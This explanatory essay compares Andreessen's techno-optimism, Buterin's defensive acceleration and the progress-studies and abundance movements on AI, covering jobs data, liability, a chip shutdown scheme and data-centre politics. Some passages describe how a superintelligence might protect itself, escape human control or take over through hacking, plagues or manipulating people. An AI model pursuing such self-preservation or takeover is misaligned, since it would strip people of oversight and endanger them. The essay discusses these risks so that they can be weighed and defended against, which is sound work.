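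Andreessen's other argument is that markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker adds to output, and that technology raises it. Technology often does, but technology that replaces workers always raises average output per worker without necessarily raising marginal productivity. If AI lets one clerk do the work of ten, output per clerk rises tenfold, but a second clerk may add almost nothing. Andreessen cites 300 years of history as proof. Wages did follow productivity over the whole period, but the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, and most people who started work in 1780 died before wages caught up.

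If wages did fall, people would have to live on what they owned or on government payments. Andreessen accepts a welfare system for the vulnerable but rejects a universal basic income, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state."

### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed figures come from a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed the payrolls of American firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. Their total employment grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those in which it could help with or do the most tasks, employment still grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

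The youngest workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths, so employment in the exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Employers mostly adjusted by hiring fewer beginners, not by dismissing more of them or changing base pay.

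Andreessen expects AI to make workers more productive and so better paid. One result suggests this may be true of some jobs but not others. Employment fell among young people in occupations where people mostly have AI do the task for them. Where people use it more as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) warn in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

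Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires. Beginners need supervision, which is harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to prefer people who already know the job. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, so research that considers only AI may attribute the effects of remote work to it. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested both explanations with 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, each predicted that by 2025 the junior share of new hires would fall about five percentage points more among financial analysts than among carpenters. When both were included in the same model, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared.

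The timing of the fall in junior hiring helps their case. Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that it began about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that Temple economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

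The Stanford gap persists, however, after the researchers adjust for remote work, including with data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. It also kept widening into 2026, when working from home was no longer new. Lambert and Schindler, whose data stop in 2025, say they haven't ruled out strong effects from AI. Both explanations could be true. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into routine tasks that software could then take over.

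Graduate unemployment gives less cause for alarm. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined American survey data for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. It found no spike compared with earlier summers and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the result. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young workers with and without degrees, though graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

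These results don't contradict the Stanford ones as much as they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a shop counts as employed. About 42% of recent American graduates were in jobs that don't normally need a degree in the second quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). But the share was around 40% long before ChatGPT.

European studies disagree in a similar way. The ifo Institute in Munich reported on 9 November 2026 that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed German occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, while total employment in exposed occupations had grown by 1.8%. Eurofound, an EU agency, had concluded in September that the evidence from 27 countries didn't show a disproportionate effect on the young. It found that hiring rates fell between 2022 and 2025 by about 11%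 for people under 30 and about 13% for those aged 30 to 49. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports both studies.

Andreessen has been right so far that AI wouldn't cause mass unemployment. AI probably explains some of the trouble young workers have had, but nobody knows how much. None of these studies tests his guarantee, which has to hold when AI is cheap and can do nearly all the work.

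### The enemies list and other complaints

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names that include existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, risk management, and trust and safety (the work of keeping fraud and abuse off online services). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* criticizes him for spoiling a powerful argument about the harm of delay with this list. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which employed many people in trust and safety, and his own firm has a written code of ethics.

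Axios also offers a charitable reading, that Andreessen put the terms in quotation marks because he objects to good ideas taken too far. He does write that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. His comments elsewhere are also milder than the list. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, James Pethokoukis asked him about AI's dangers, and he replied that every new technology since fire has brought risks and that people should work out how to reduce them. Most people would call that risk management. His real objection is to the strictest form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may use a technology until someone proves it harmless. That rule would stop almost everything, but few of the people his list is aimed at support it.

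Other critics attacked Andreessen's politics and economics. Meyer called the manifesto utopian. Andreessen answers that he only expects humanity to be "slouching towards utopia", a phrase he takes from the economist Brad DeLong, through small improvements by flawed people. He says he follows what Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which accepts human limits and sees trade-offs everywhere. But he also writes that more technology can solve any material problem and that we should drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", and these claims don't fit very well with that vision.

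Gizmodo called Andreessen's essay a "hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics". Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he accepted only the word "hodgepodge", and that Democrats in the 1990s would have found his views perfectly conventional. His second point is fair for the passages on growth and productivity, but the guarantee of high employment is a much stronger claim.

Andreessen also invests in AI companies for a living. He replies, in effect, that the other side has interests too, since he thinks large AI companies want safety rules that keep smaller competitors out. Neither side is right or wrong because of its interests, but Andreessen's may explain the manifesto's tone. Venture capitalists make their money by backing founders, and he told Pethokoukis that he pictured his reader as a 22-year-old deciding whether to start a company, and that finding another dozen Elon Musks would make the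 effort worthwhile.

### Since the manifesto

Andreessen Horowitz still stands by the essay. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued a podcast about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026). The podcast's summary presents technology as a force for growth and abundance and mentions its benefits for marginalised communities. The two founders recorded the conversation in October 2023, so it doesn't cover what economists have since learned about young workers.

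The firm has also moved into electoral politics. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It still gives its critics a hearing, as in the debate between Verdon and Buterin.

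## What would defensive acceleration speed up, and what would it hold back?

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, would speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, such as air filters and secure software. It would hold back the kinds of AI that could displace humans. Since January 2025, Buterin has also wanted a way to shut down most of the world's AI chips in an emergency.

### Buterin's reply to Andreessen

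In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agrees with Andreessen that delay does great harm. A chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips during both world wars, but the overall rise is much larger. Buterin complains that medical regulators treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy but 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. He is uneasy about slowing even a single industry, because other industries depend on it.

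Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about what makes technology turn out well. New inventions often repair the damage that older ones did, but Buterin thinks this happens only when people deliberately pursue it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which worry about the climate led governments and companies to pay for research. Buterin credits these decisions, not the "techno-capital machine". Solar power is his weaker example, because competing manufacturers did much of the cost-cutting once subsidies had created a market, whereas no company would have repaired the ozone layer for profit.

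Buterin makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake the human one. He compares its rise to humans surpassing monkeys, while people who dismiss the danger usually compare it to the printing press or the aeroplane, which pessimists were wrong about. He argues that a superintelligent system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, that humans could get in the way of both, and that nobody knows how to reliably make such a system care about people. Buterin admits that this argument is speculative and has many steps, but thinks it has survived enough scrutiny to deserve some worry.

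Even if people survived, Buterin doubts they would stay in charge. Legally owning a superintelligence, he writes, would be like an eight-year-old owning an adult slave, who could probably talk the child into signing a release. He also fears that a dictator with AI would no longer need soldiers and officials, who have sometimes refused to carry out atrocities. OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he suspects that a political elite of that size could use similar tools to control a country.

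One popular answer is to let many AI systems compete so that none dominates. Buterin likes the aim but doubts that the balance would last. He points to Ethereum, where more than 70% of the computers that secure the network once ran a single program called Prysm. That share fell below 45% only because people worked to promote the alternatives. He doesn't want one body in charge of AI either, and in his online polls most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly.

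### What the "d" stands for

The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential, which here means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin links the four by arguing that small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as the Swiss did in their mountains. On the open Eurasian steppe, where defence was hard, people conquered or were conquered. He therefore expects technology that makes defence easier to help free societies survive.

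Defences that protect a free society from invasion can also protect a tyranny. North Korea's rulers have lasted partly because attacking them would be so destructive. Defences can also protect rulers from their own people, as castles protected lords from their peasants. Buterin partly answers this objection by asking for defences that individuals and communities hold themselves.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, considers what happens if defence, decentralisation or acceleration is removed. Without defence, the approach becomes e/acc with power spread more widely, and attackers get stronger tools along with everyone else. Without decentralisation, it leads towards governments that watch everybody for the sake of safety. Without acceleration, people give up enormous benefits, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

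### Four kinds of defence

Buterin counts anti-missile systems among physical defences, but he thinks sturdy infrastructure is the most underrated one. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains, so producing food and power locally would save many lives. He cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukrainians online after Russia invaded, as an existing example.

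For biological defence, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months. Air filters slow the virus down, a pocket device detects it from a single breath, and about 60% of people wear a mask or stay at home when the device alerts them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others, and the 60% who cooperate infect nobody. Each infected person would then infect two others on average, so the outbreak would still grow. Filters that halved the spread would bring that number down to one, the threshold at which an outbreak stops growing, so they would have to do slightly better than that for it to shrink. The plan doesn't require anyone to be ordered to do anything, which is a large part of the appeal for Buterin, who blames pandemic mandates for a lasting political backlash.

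His favourite tool for cyber defence is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Because governments already sign the data in a passport's chip, a person could use such a proof to show a website that they hold a valid passport and have not registered before, without giving their name. The website could keep out spammers without holding a list of names that a hacker or a government could seize.

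Informational defence covers cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin's example is Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Suppose 80% of raters lean left and 20% lean right. If 90% of the left and 10% of the right find one note helpful, and 60% of each side find another helpful, the first note wins a simple count by 74% to 60%. Community Notes would favour the second, because its algorithm discounts support that a rater's usual politics would predict. On the most divisive questions, though, no note may satisfy both sides, and the misleading post then stands uncorrected.

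### An older idea, with a new concern about power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar proposal in *Existential Risks* (2002), which he called differential technological development. He thought people might be unable to stop a dangerous technology for good but could influence the order in which technologies arrived. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could build tiny machines as weapons.

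Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They asked research funders and governments to delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. Some risk-reducing technologies make a dangerous technology safer, as better containment does for a virus laboratory. Others protect people from its effects, as vaccines do, or replace it with something that has the same benefits, such as research on harmless stand-ins for a deadly virus.

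Buterin acknowledges this debt, but he also demands that defences not concentrate power, which the older principle doesn't require. A world government, for example, could practise differential technological development very thoroughly. As a warning, Buterin quotes a description of the "freedom tag", a device everyone would wear that would upload sound and video for machines to interpret. Bostrom imagined it in 2019 while asking what it would take to control a technology that let almost anyone destroy a city.

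### How to tell which side a technology helps

Political scientists since Robert Jervis in 1978 have asked how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar a defender spends. Air filters do well by this measure. They work against any airborne germ, including one nobody has identified, and they don't help anyone spread disease.

Whether a technology favours defenders can change when other technologies do. High stone walls favoured defenders for most of the Middle Ages. In the winter of 1494–95, Charles VIII of France marched through Italy with mobile cannon, and a castle that had reportedly withstood a seven-year siege fell in eight hours. Within a few decades Italian engineers were building low, thick walls, angled so that defenders could fire along every face, and sieges took months again. But the new walls were expensive. The republic of Siena couldn't pay for both its fortifications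 and a sufficient army, and it lost its independence in 1555.

Software raises the same question. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Attackers find a share *a* of the flaws, and defenders find a share *d* and repair everything they find. Attackers can then use 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws.

| Share attackers find | Share defenders find | Flaws attackers can use |
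|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 |

If both sides get better search tools at the same pace, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit eventually. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). The last row shows that defenders with a large enough head start can skip the dangerous middle stage. The model overstates the defenders' advantage, though, because hospitals and factories often run software for years without installing published fixes.

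### Making somebody pay

In his first essay, Buterin said little about how to slow anything down. AI safety researchers objected that strong AI might arrive in about three years and superintelligence three years after that, which would leave no time for vaccines and air filters to spread. He called this the most compelling criticism he had received, and in 2025 he answered it by asking what regulation he would support if the danger were high and superintelligence only five years away.

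Buterin distrusts rules tied too closely to the conditions of one moment. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a strong model for about $6 million, although that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Buterin also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

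Legal liability avoids some of these problems, because a court can hold someone responsible for damage without defining a dangerous model in advance. Buterin considers four groups that could be held liable.

- **Users** decide what the AI does. If they had to pay for harm, they would prefer tools that regularly check what the user wants, and avoid systems that act alone for long periods. But some users are poor or anonymous, and could never pay for a disaster.
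- **Deployers**, who offer AI as a service, usually have more money and can refuse dangerous requests.
- **Developers** have the most influence over how safe a model is. A developer who has published a model's weights no longer controls it, so Buterin would tie responsibility to control. People could build things they don't control, or keep control and use perhaps a fifth of it for society's purposes.
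- **Owners of hijacked equipment** would pay if an AI system took over their machines to cause a catastrophe. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, would have a strong reason to secure its computers.

Liability deters a company less effectively when the damage it could do exceeds what it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It therefore has a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance would help with large accidents, though no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Liability is better suited to the smaller disasters that might come earlier.

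### A weekly signature for the world's AI chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year in which governments treated AI as a wartime emergency could accomplish as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

1. Manufacturers fit a tamper-resistant control chip to industrial AI hardware, but not to consumer devices.
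2. Each week, major international bodies publish three digital signatures. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The same signatures work for every device in the world, so nobody can keep one country's machines running without keeping all of them running.
5. In an emergency, a body withholds its signature and the machines stop.

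The fourth step is the cleverest, because armies usually escape rules that officials enforce case by case. Buterin also argues that the scheme would do developers little harm until someone used it, and that the nuisance of connecting every week would discourage governments from extending it to laptops.

The scheme would take time to become useful, because chips already in data centres would lack the lock. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and the old chips kept running, the old chips would still make up an eighth of the total after three years, so the scheme couldn't deliver even a 90% cut until the fourth. If superintelligence is five years away, the scheme would have to start almost at once.

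Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body stop AI. If each body independently failed to sign one week in a hundred, through error or for political advantage, the world's data centres would stop once or twice a year. Requiring only two signatures would make stoppages rarer, but two bodies could then outvote a third that had noticed a danger.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that in five years a laptop will do what only a supercomputer can do now. If better algorithms tripled what a chip could do each year, a tenth of the chips would match the whole original stock after about two years. A 90% cut lasting two years would therefore leave developers roughly where they started, and the idle chips could then all come back at once. The two-year delay would help only if people used it to prepare.

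By late 2026 Buterin was willing to support a milder slowdown without waiting for an emergency. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports his post of 8 November, published days after voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Buterin wrote that slower growth in computing power seemed "quite net good". He argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do within four years, and probably sooner, what larger ones could do in two. On his figures, the slowdown would therefore last two years at most. Meanwhile people could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and science would be delayed by much less because it depends on more than AI. In 2023, by contrast, slowing even a single industry had made him nervous.

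### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated for 98 minutes in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), first released on 25 March. Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, and Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, also took part. The conversation began with thermodynamics and took almost half an hour to reach the speakers' main disagreement. They spent about 18 minutes on open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, and only about eight on whether to slow AI down. The publisher describes the central question as whether anyone can steer acceleration at all.

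In other statements from 2026, Verdon said that nobody can stop progress, whereas Buterin wrote that people should choose "a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes Buterin's post, which he published on X in February.

Buterin shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power and his support for open source, but he doesn't think wide access to AI is enough. In his view, spreading AI widely may prevent a dictatorship but leaves everyone exposed if the technology favours attackers. If an open model helped someone design a pathogen, ten million other people with the same model would still need a vaccine.

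### Attempts to put it into practice

Buterin has paid for some of this himself. In 2021 he received a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, which financed two organisations. One of them, Balvi, funds work on airborne disease, including vaccines, cheap tests and software that looks for early signs of an epidemic in public data, and requires its projects to be open source. Buterin reported progress in January 2025 but conceded that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary.

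*d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended a one-day summit at Ethereum's Devcon conference that November. The summit's themes ranged from secure cryptocurrency to public debate, disease and longevity. Buterin was most pleased that people from such different fields took an interest in one another's work, which is a modest achievement.

Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people find co-founders, started a programme for defensive technology. According to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the programme covers participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for partners and ideas. In return, Entrepreneur First gets an option to invest $250,000 in the resulting company. Participants then spend another 12 weeks in London or San Francisco preparing to raise money from investors.

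These terms suit defences that somebody will buy, such as security software for banks, much better than they suit clean air in a bus station, where the people who benefit are passing through and won't pay for it. It will take years to tell whether the companies prevent any attacks, and attacks that never happen are hard to count.

In 2026, AI developers began a larger effort to give defenders their strongest cyber models first. In April, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the general public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The scheme, Project Glasswing, aimed to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools, as in the last row of the table above. By Anthropic's own account, the model found thousands of serious flaws, but finding a flaw helps defenders only after someone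 repairs it and users install the repair. OpenAI has also reserved its strongest cyber tools for selected users.

Restricted release is defensive and differential, but not very decentralised, because the company decides who counts as a defender. It can easily overlook volunteers who maintain obscure but essential programs. The defenders' head start lasts only until a competitor or an open-weight developer catches up.

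### What if there is only one try?

Buterin's examples of recovery all involve slow problems. Londoners breathed filthy air for generations before the Great Smog of 1952 persuaded Parliament to act, and they still had time to fix it. A superintelligence that escaped human control might not allow a second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about this for two decades, did so again in a May 2026 essay on the "irretrievability" of superintelligence, which Shapira discussed in the podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026). On this view, tests on weaker systems can't fully prepare people for a superintelligence, because they can't try again if they fail to control the first one.

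Buterin replies by asking how an AI system would take over. It might hack the world's computers, release an engineered plague or persuade people to trust it and distrust each other, and each of these methods has a matching defence. Secure computers and clean air would make a takeover harder for an AI that relied on hacking or a plague, and they would be useful even if no AI attempted one.

Persuasion is the hardest to defend against. An AI system can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, because it is easy to see whether someone clicked, paid or voted. A system that protects people has to distinguish a trick from a good argument, and there is no simple test for that. A superintelligence might also find a method of attack that isn't on the list. Buterin concedes that people using tools by hand couldn't compete with a system that thought a thousand times faster, which is why he hopes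 people will eventually merge with AI. His defences therefore protect much better against criminals with AI or a moderately capable rogue system than against a superintelligence.

### Shields that help attackers

Most tools can help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds software flaws helps people who repair them and people who exploit them, and the laboratory methods used to develop a vaccine quickly can also help someone make a virus. Even a purely defensive technology can encourage an attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could block retaliation would be less deterred from striking first. Buterin's own list of defensive technologies includes missile defence.

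He accepts that the categories will never be exact, and compares defence to freedom, a principle people find useful even though they disagree about what it covers. This reply is reasonable for clear cases, since people don't need a perfect classification to see that air filters are safer to spread than instructions for making pathogens. But for software, and especially general-purpose AI, the category is less informative than the timing, because defenders benefit only if they act before attackers get the same tool.

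### Who runs the defences?

Large, central organisations run some of the best defences. Starlink helped Ukraine, but one company owns it, and in 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage for an attack on Russian ships near Crimea. Buterin replies that central institutions can also be a source of danger. He points to the World Health Organization's long reluctance to say that Covid was airborne, and to the possibility that government-funded research caused the pandemic. Both points may be fair, but neither shows that decentralised groups would have produced and distributed billions of vaccine doses.

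Buterin's computing pause also depends on three powerful institutions, but their power would be unusually narrow. Each could stop the machines by withholding a signature but couldn't use them. He continues to oppose broader control. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his criticism of a strategy in which safety-minded laboratories race ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He thought it could create mistrust even among those laboratories, and he preferred wider defensive capacity and more access to open-weight AI.

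One way to pay for defences that protect everyone, if governments don't, is quadratic funding, which Buterin has promoted. A central fund tops up small donations, so that if *n* people give amounts *c₁* to *cₙ*, the project should receive (√*c₁* + … + √*cₙ*)². A hundred people who give $1 each earn the project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 earns it only $100. The formula rewards broad support, but this makes funding depend on popularity, and one person can exploit it by posing as many donors. Buterin has since helped to design deep funding, in which jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgements to the rest.

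Holding back dangerous technology requires people to agree on what is harmful, which has proved harder than funding what is good. When Twitter influencers collected some of the largest sums in one of these funding rounds, Buterin proposed letting donors also pay to reduce a project's money. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups find it very hard to deal with harm, and that this is why even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

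## How do progress studies and the abundance movement treat AI?

Supporters of progress studies and the abundance movement want AI to spread quickly, but unlike Andreessen they expect government to play a large role. They want officials to approve power stations sooner, pay for research that companies neglect, and test dangerous models. Most of them treat AI's risks as problems that people can solve while development continues. That approach is sensible for accidents and misuse, but harder to defend for a system that people might permanently lose control of.

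### Progress as something to study and promote

Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen proposed "progress studies" in an Atlantic article in July 2019. In extracts Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution as *We need a new science of progress* (2019), they define progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complain that scholars who study its causes rarely work together. Anyone asking how to find and train the most talented students, for example, has to read psychologists on tests, sociologists on networks and economists on the places that produce inventors.

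Some sociologists and scholars of technology objected that they already studied progress. Collison and Cowen wanted to speed progress up as well as explain it, and called their field "closer to medicine than biology" (quoted in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *On Progress*). Collison keeps a list of responses to their article, including the online magazine Works in Progress.

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, has applied the idea to dangerous technology. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress), he describes safety as an achievement of progress, like wealth. People have always lived with plague, famine and fire. Technology reduced those dangers but added new ones, such as boiler explosions and car crashes, which people then reduced, usually after someone had died. Early X-ray machines, for example, had no shielding, and many technicians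 lost their hands to radiation damage. In the twentieth century, people increasingly demanded tests before a product went on sale. Crawford thinks this was rational, because people whose lives are already fairly safe have more to lose from a new hazard.

Crawford considers testing an AI model as much a part of progress as inventing the seat belt was. He calls his attitude solutionism and contrasts it with both complacency and defeatism. His concern about safety doesn't depend on AI developing goals of its own, because ordinary bugs in software that runs aircraft or power plants could cause disasters. His political argument is that people are already worried about AI, and if its supporters offer no plan, voters will accept someone else's, perhaps an agency that approves almost nothing for decades.

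Crawford was more specific in June 2024, when he debated Clara Collier, editor of Asterisk and a sympathiser of effective altruism, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* He wants developers to test models before release, monitor them afterwards and plan ahead with responsible scaling policies, under which safeguards increase with a model's abilities. He opposes licensing chips or training runs, and requiring an agency to approve each system.

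Crawford's model is Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers devised tests for wiring, building materials and firefighting equipment in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Insurers backed it because they paid when buildings burned down. He compares it to METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, but AI doesn't yet have an insurance industry with that much money at stake.

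### The abundance argument

Ezra Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson published *Abundance* in 2025. Farrell's *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having* gives their central question as "Can we solve our problems with supply?" They argue that Americans, and liberals in particular, have become too good at stopping things. Zoning rules forbid blocks of flats, environmental reviews meant to restrain polluters also delay clean energy, and scientists spend their time applying for grants. Most of these rules were made for good reasons, but together they can prevent a government from carrying out its own plans. California's voters, for example, approved a high-speed railway in 2008, and no passenger has yet travelled on it.

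Klein and Thompson want a government that removes these obstacles and also builds things itself. Supporters of the movement often cite Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid vaccines in advance and sped up their regulatory approval. Klein and Thompson's book opens with a scene from a prosperous future in which people share the wealth that AI creates. Andreessen relies on falling prices to spread the gains, whereas Klein and Thompson think political action is also needed.

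### Permits in return for security

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has turned these ideas into the most detailed proposals on AI. In a submission to the White House, the Institute for Progress (2025) recommended "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of AI chips that use at least 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The government would speed up permits, give builders priority for scarce equipment such as turbines, and help finance new power plants. In return, companies would have to protect their models from foreign intelligence services.

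Offering fast permits in exchange for security is meant to counter companies' incentive to spend too little on it. A company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't, but if every company has to meet the same standard to get fast permits, none falls behind by meeting it. The Institute added that no AI training centre could yet withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers.

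The submission also recommended public funding for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, and a government team to evaluate models for national security dangers. It recommended tighter controls on chip exports as well. Under the rules at the time, many foreign firms could each buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, so sixty shell companies could collect about 100,000, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. The agency that enforces the controls had requested another $32 million, about a quarter of the price of a fighter jet.

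In August 2025 the Institute for Progress published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals. Its introduction, *Preparing for Launch*, argues, as Bostrom does, that the order in which technologies arrive matters. It adds that companies won't choose the best order without help. The proposed projects include the following.

| Project | What it would do | Why companies might neglect it |
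|---|---|---|
| The Replication Engine | Use AI to check published scientific studies | Few customers pay to check other people's research |
| Biotech's Lost Archive | Open regulators' records of failed drugs to AI developers | The records sit with a government agency |
| The Great Refactor | Use AI to rewrite essential open-source code that has security flaws | Everyone uses the code, but nobody has to pay for it |
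| Scaling Pathogen Detection | Collect genetic data that would reveal new outbreaks | The benefit goes to the whole public |

Some of the proposals would change scientific institutions. American researchers can wait 20 months for a grant, and those who lead projects spend almost half their research time on paperwork. If a scientist directed a team of AI systems doing research, each month of waiting would delay far more research. The Institute therefore wants agencies to make grants quickly and to fund whole laboratories instead of one small project at a time.

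The Institute borrows from Buterin but criticises the older principle of differential technological development for considering only risks. It estimates that new vaccines for malaria and adult tuberculosis, along with other medicines that people know how to pursue, could save about 3.6 million lives a year. Most of the people who need them are poor, so companies have little financial incentive to develop them quickly. The Institute thinks governments should speed up these medicines as deliberately as they speed up defences.

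The Institute also judges restrictions one at a time. In cybersecurity it mostly wants to help defenders, who can install AI tools about as fast as attackers can. In biology, a virus could spread before anyone had made enough vaccine, so the Institute wants companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request.

### How this differs from e/acc and Andreessen

Verdon says nobody can stop progress. Crawford thinks it is fragile, because inventive periods were usually brief until the Industrial Revolution. This gives him a better reason than Verdon has to campaign for progress, and it leads him to pay attention to schools, films and public opinion as well as research.

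Nuclear power shows how Crawford differs from Andreessen, who told Pethokoukis that a person's opinion of it reveals basically all their other political views. Crawford wants many more reactors, and he also wants companies to test AI before they release it. Both men blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the shortage of reactors, but Crawford says he wants the commission to approve some.

### The quarrel over data centres

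The abundance movement developed its arguments about permits mainly around housing and clean energy. By 2026, data centres were the most contested building projects in America. Legislators in at least 14 states had introduced bills to freeze construction, and more than 100 local communities had passed moratoriums, according to *We've seen the data center hysterics before*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that opposes such measures. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt on new data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. A cluster in one of the Institute's zones would be at least 250 times that threshold.

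The economist Noah Smith attacked data centre bans in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. He reported that New York had imposed a moratorium in July, and that 71% of voters in one national poll thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits. Levy (2026), in the Associated Press article *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reported that by late August the opposition had transformed the midterm campaign and brought Trump to the industry's defence.

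Members of the movement disagree about whether AI belongs on their agenda. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the Abundance 2025 conference, recalled being asked for the movement's position on AI and answering, "We want nothing to do with that." Yet Inclusive Abundance, which helps to organise the movement, includes AI but not public transport among its five core policy areas. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile article, reports both facts and traces the movement's funding. Collison, for example, supplied half of a $120 million fund for abundance causes. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* calls the agenda a "very convenient tool" for large AI companies that want more energy.

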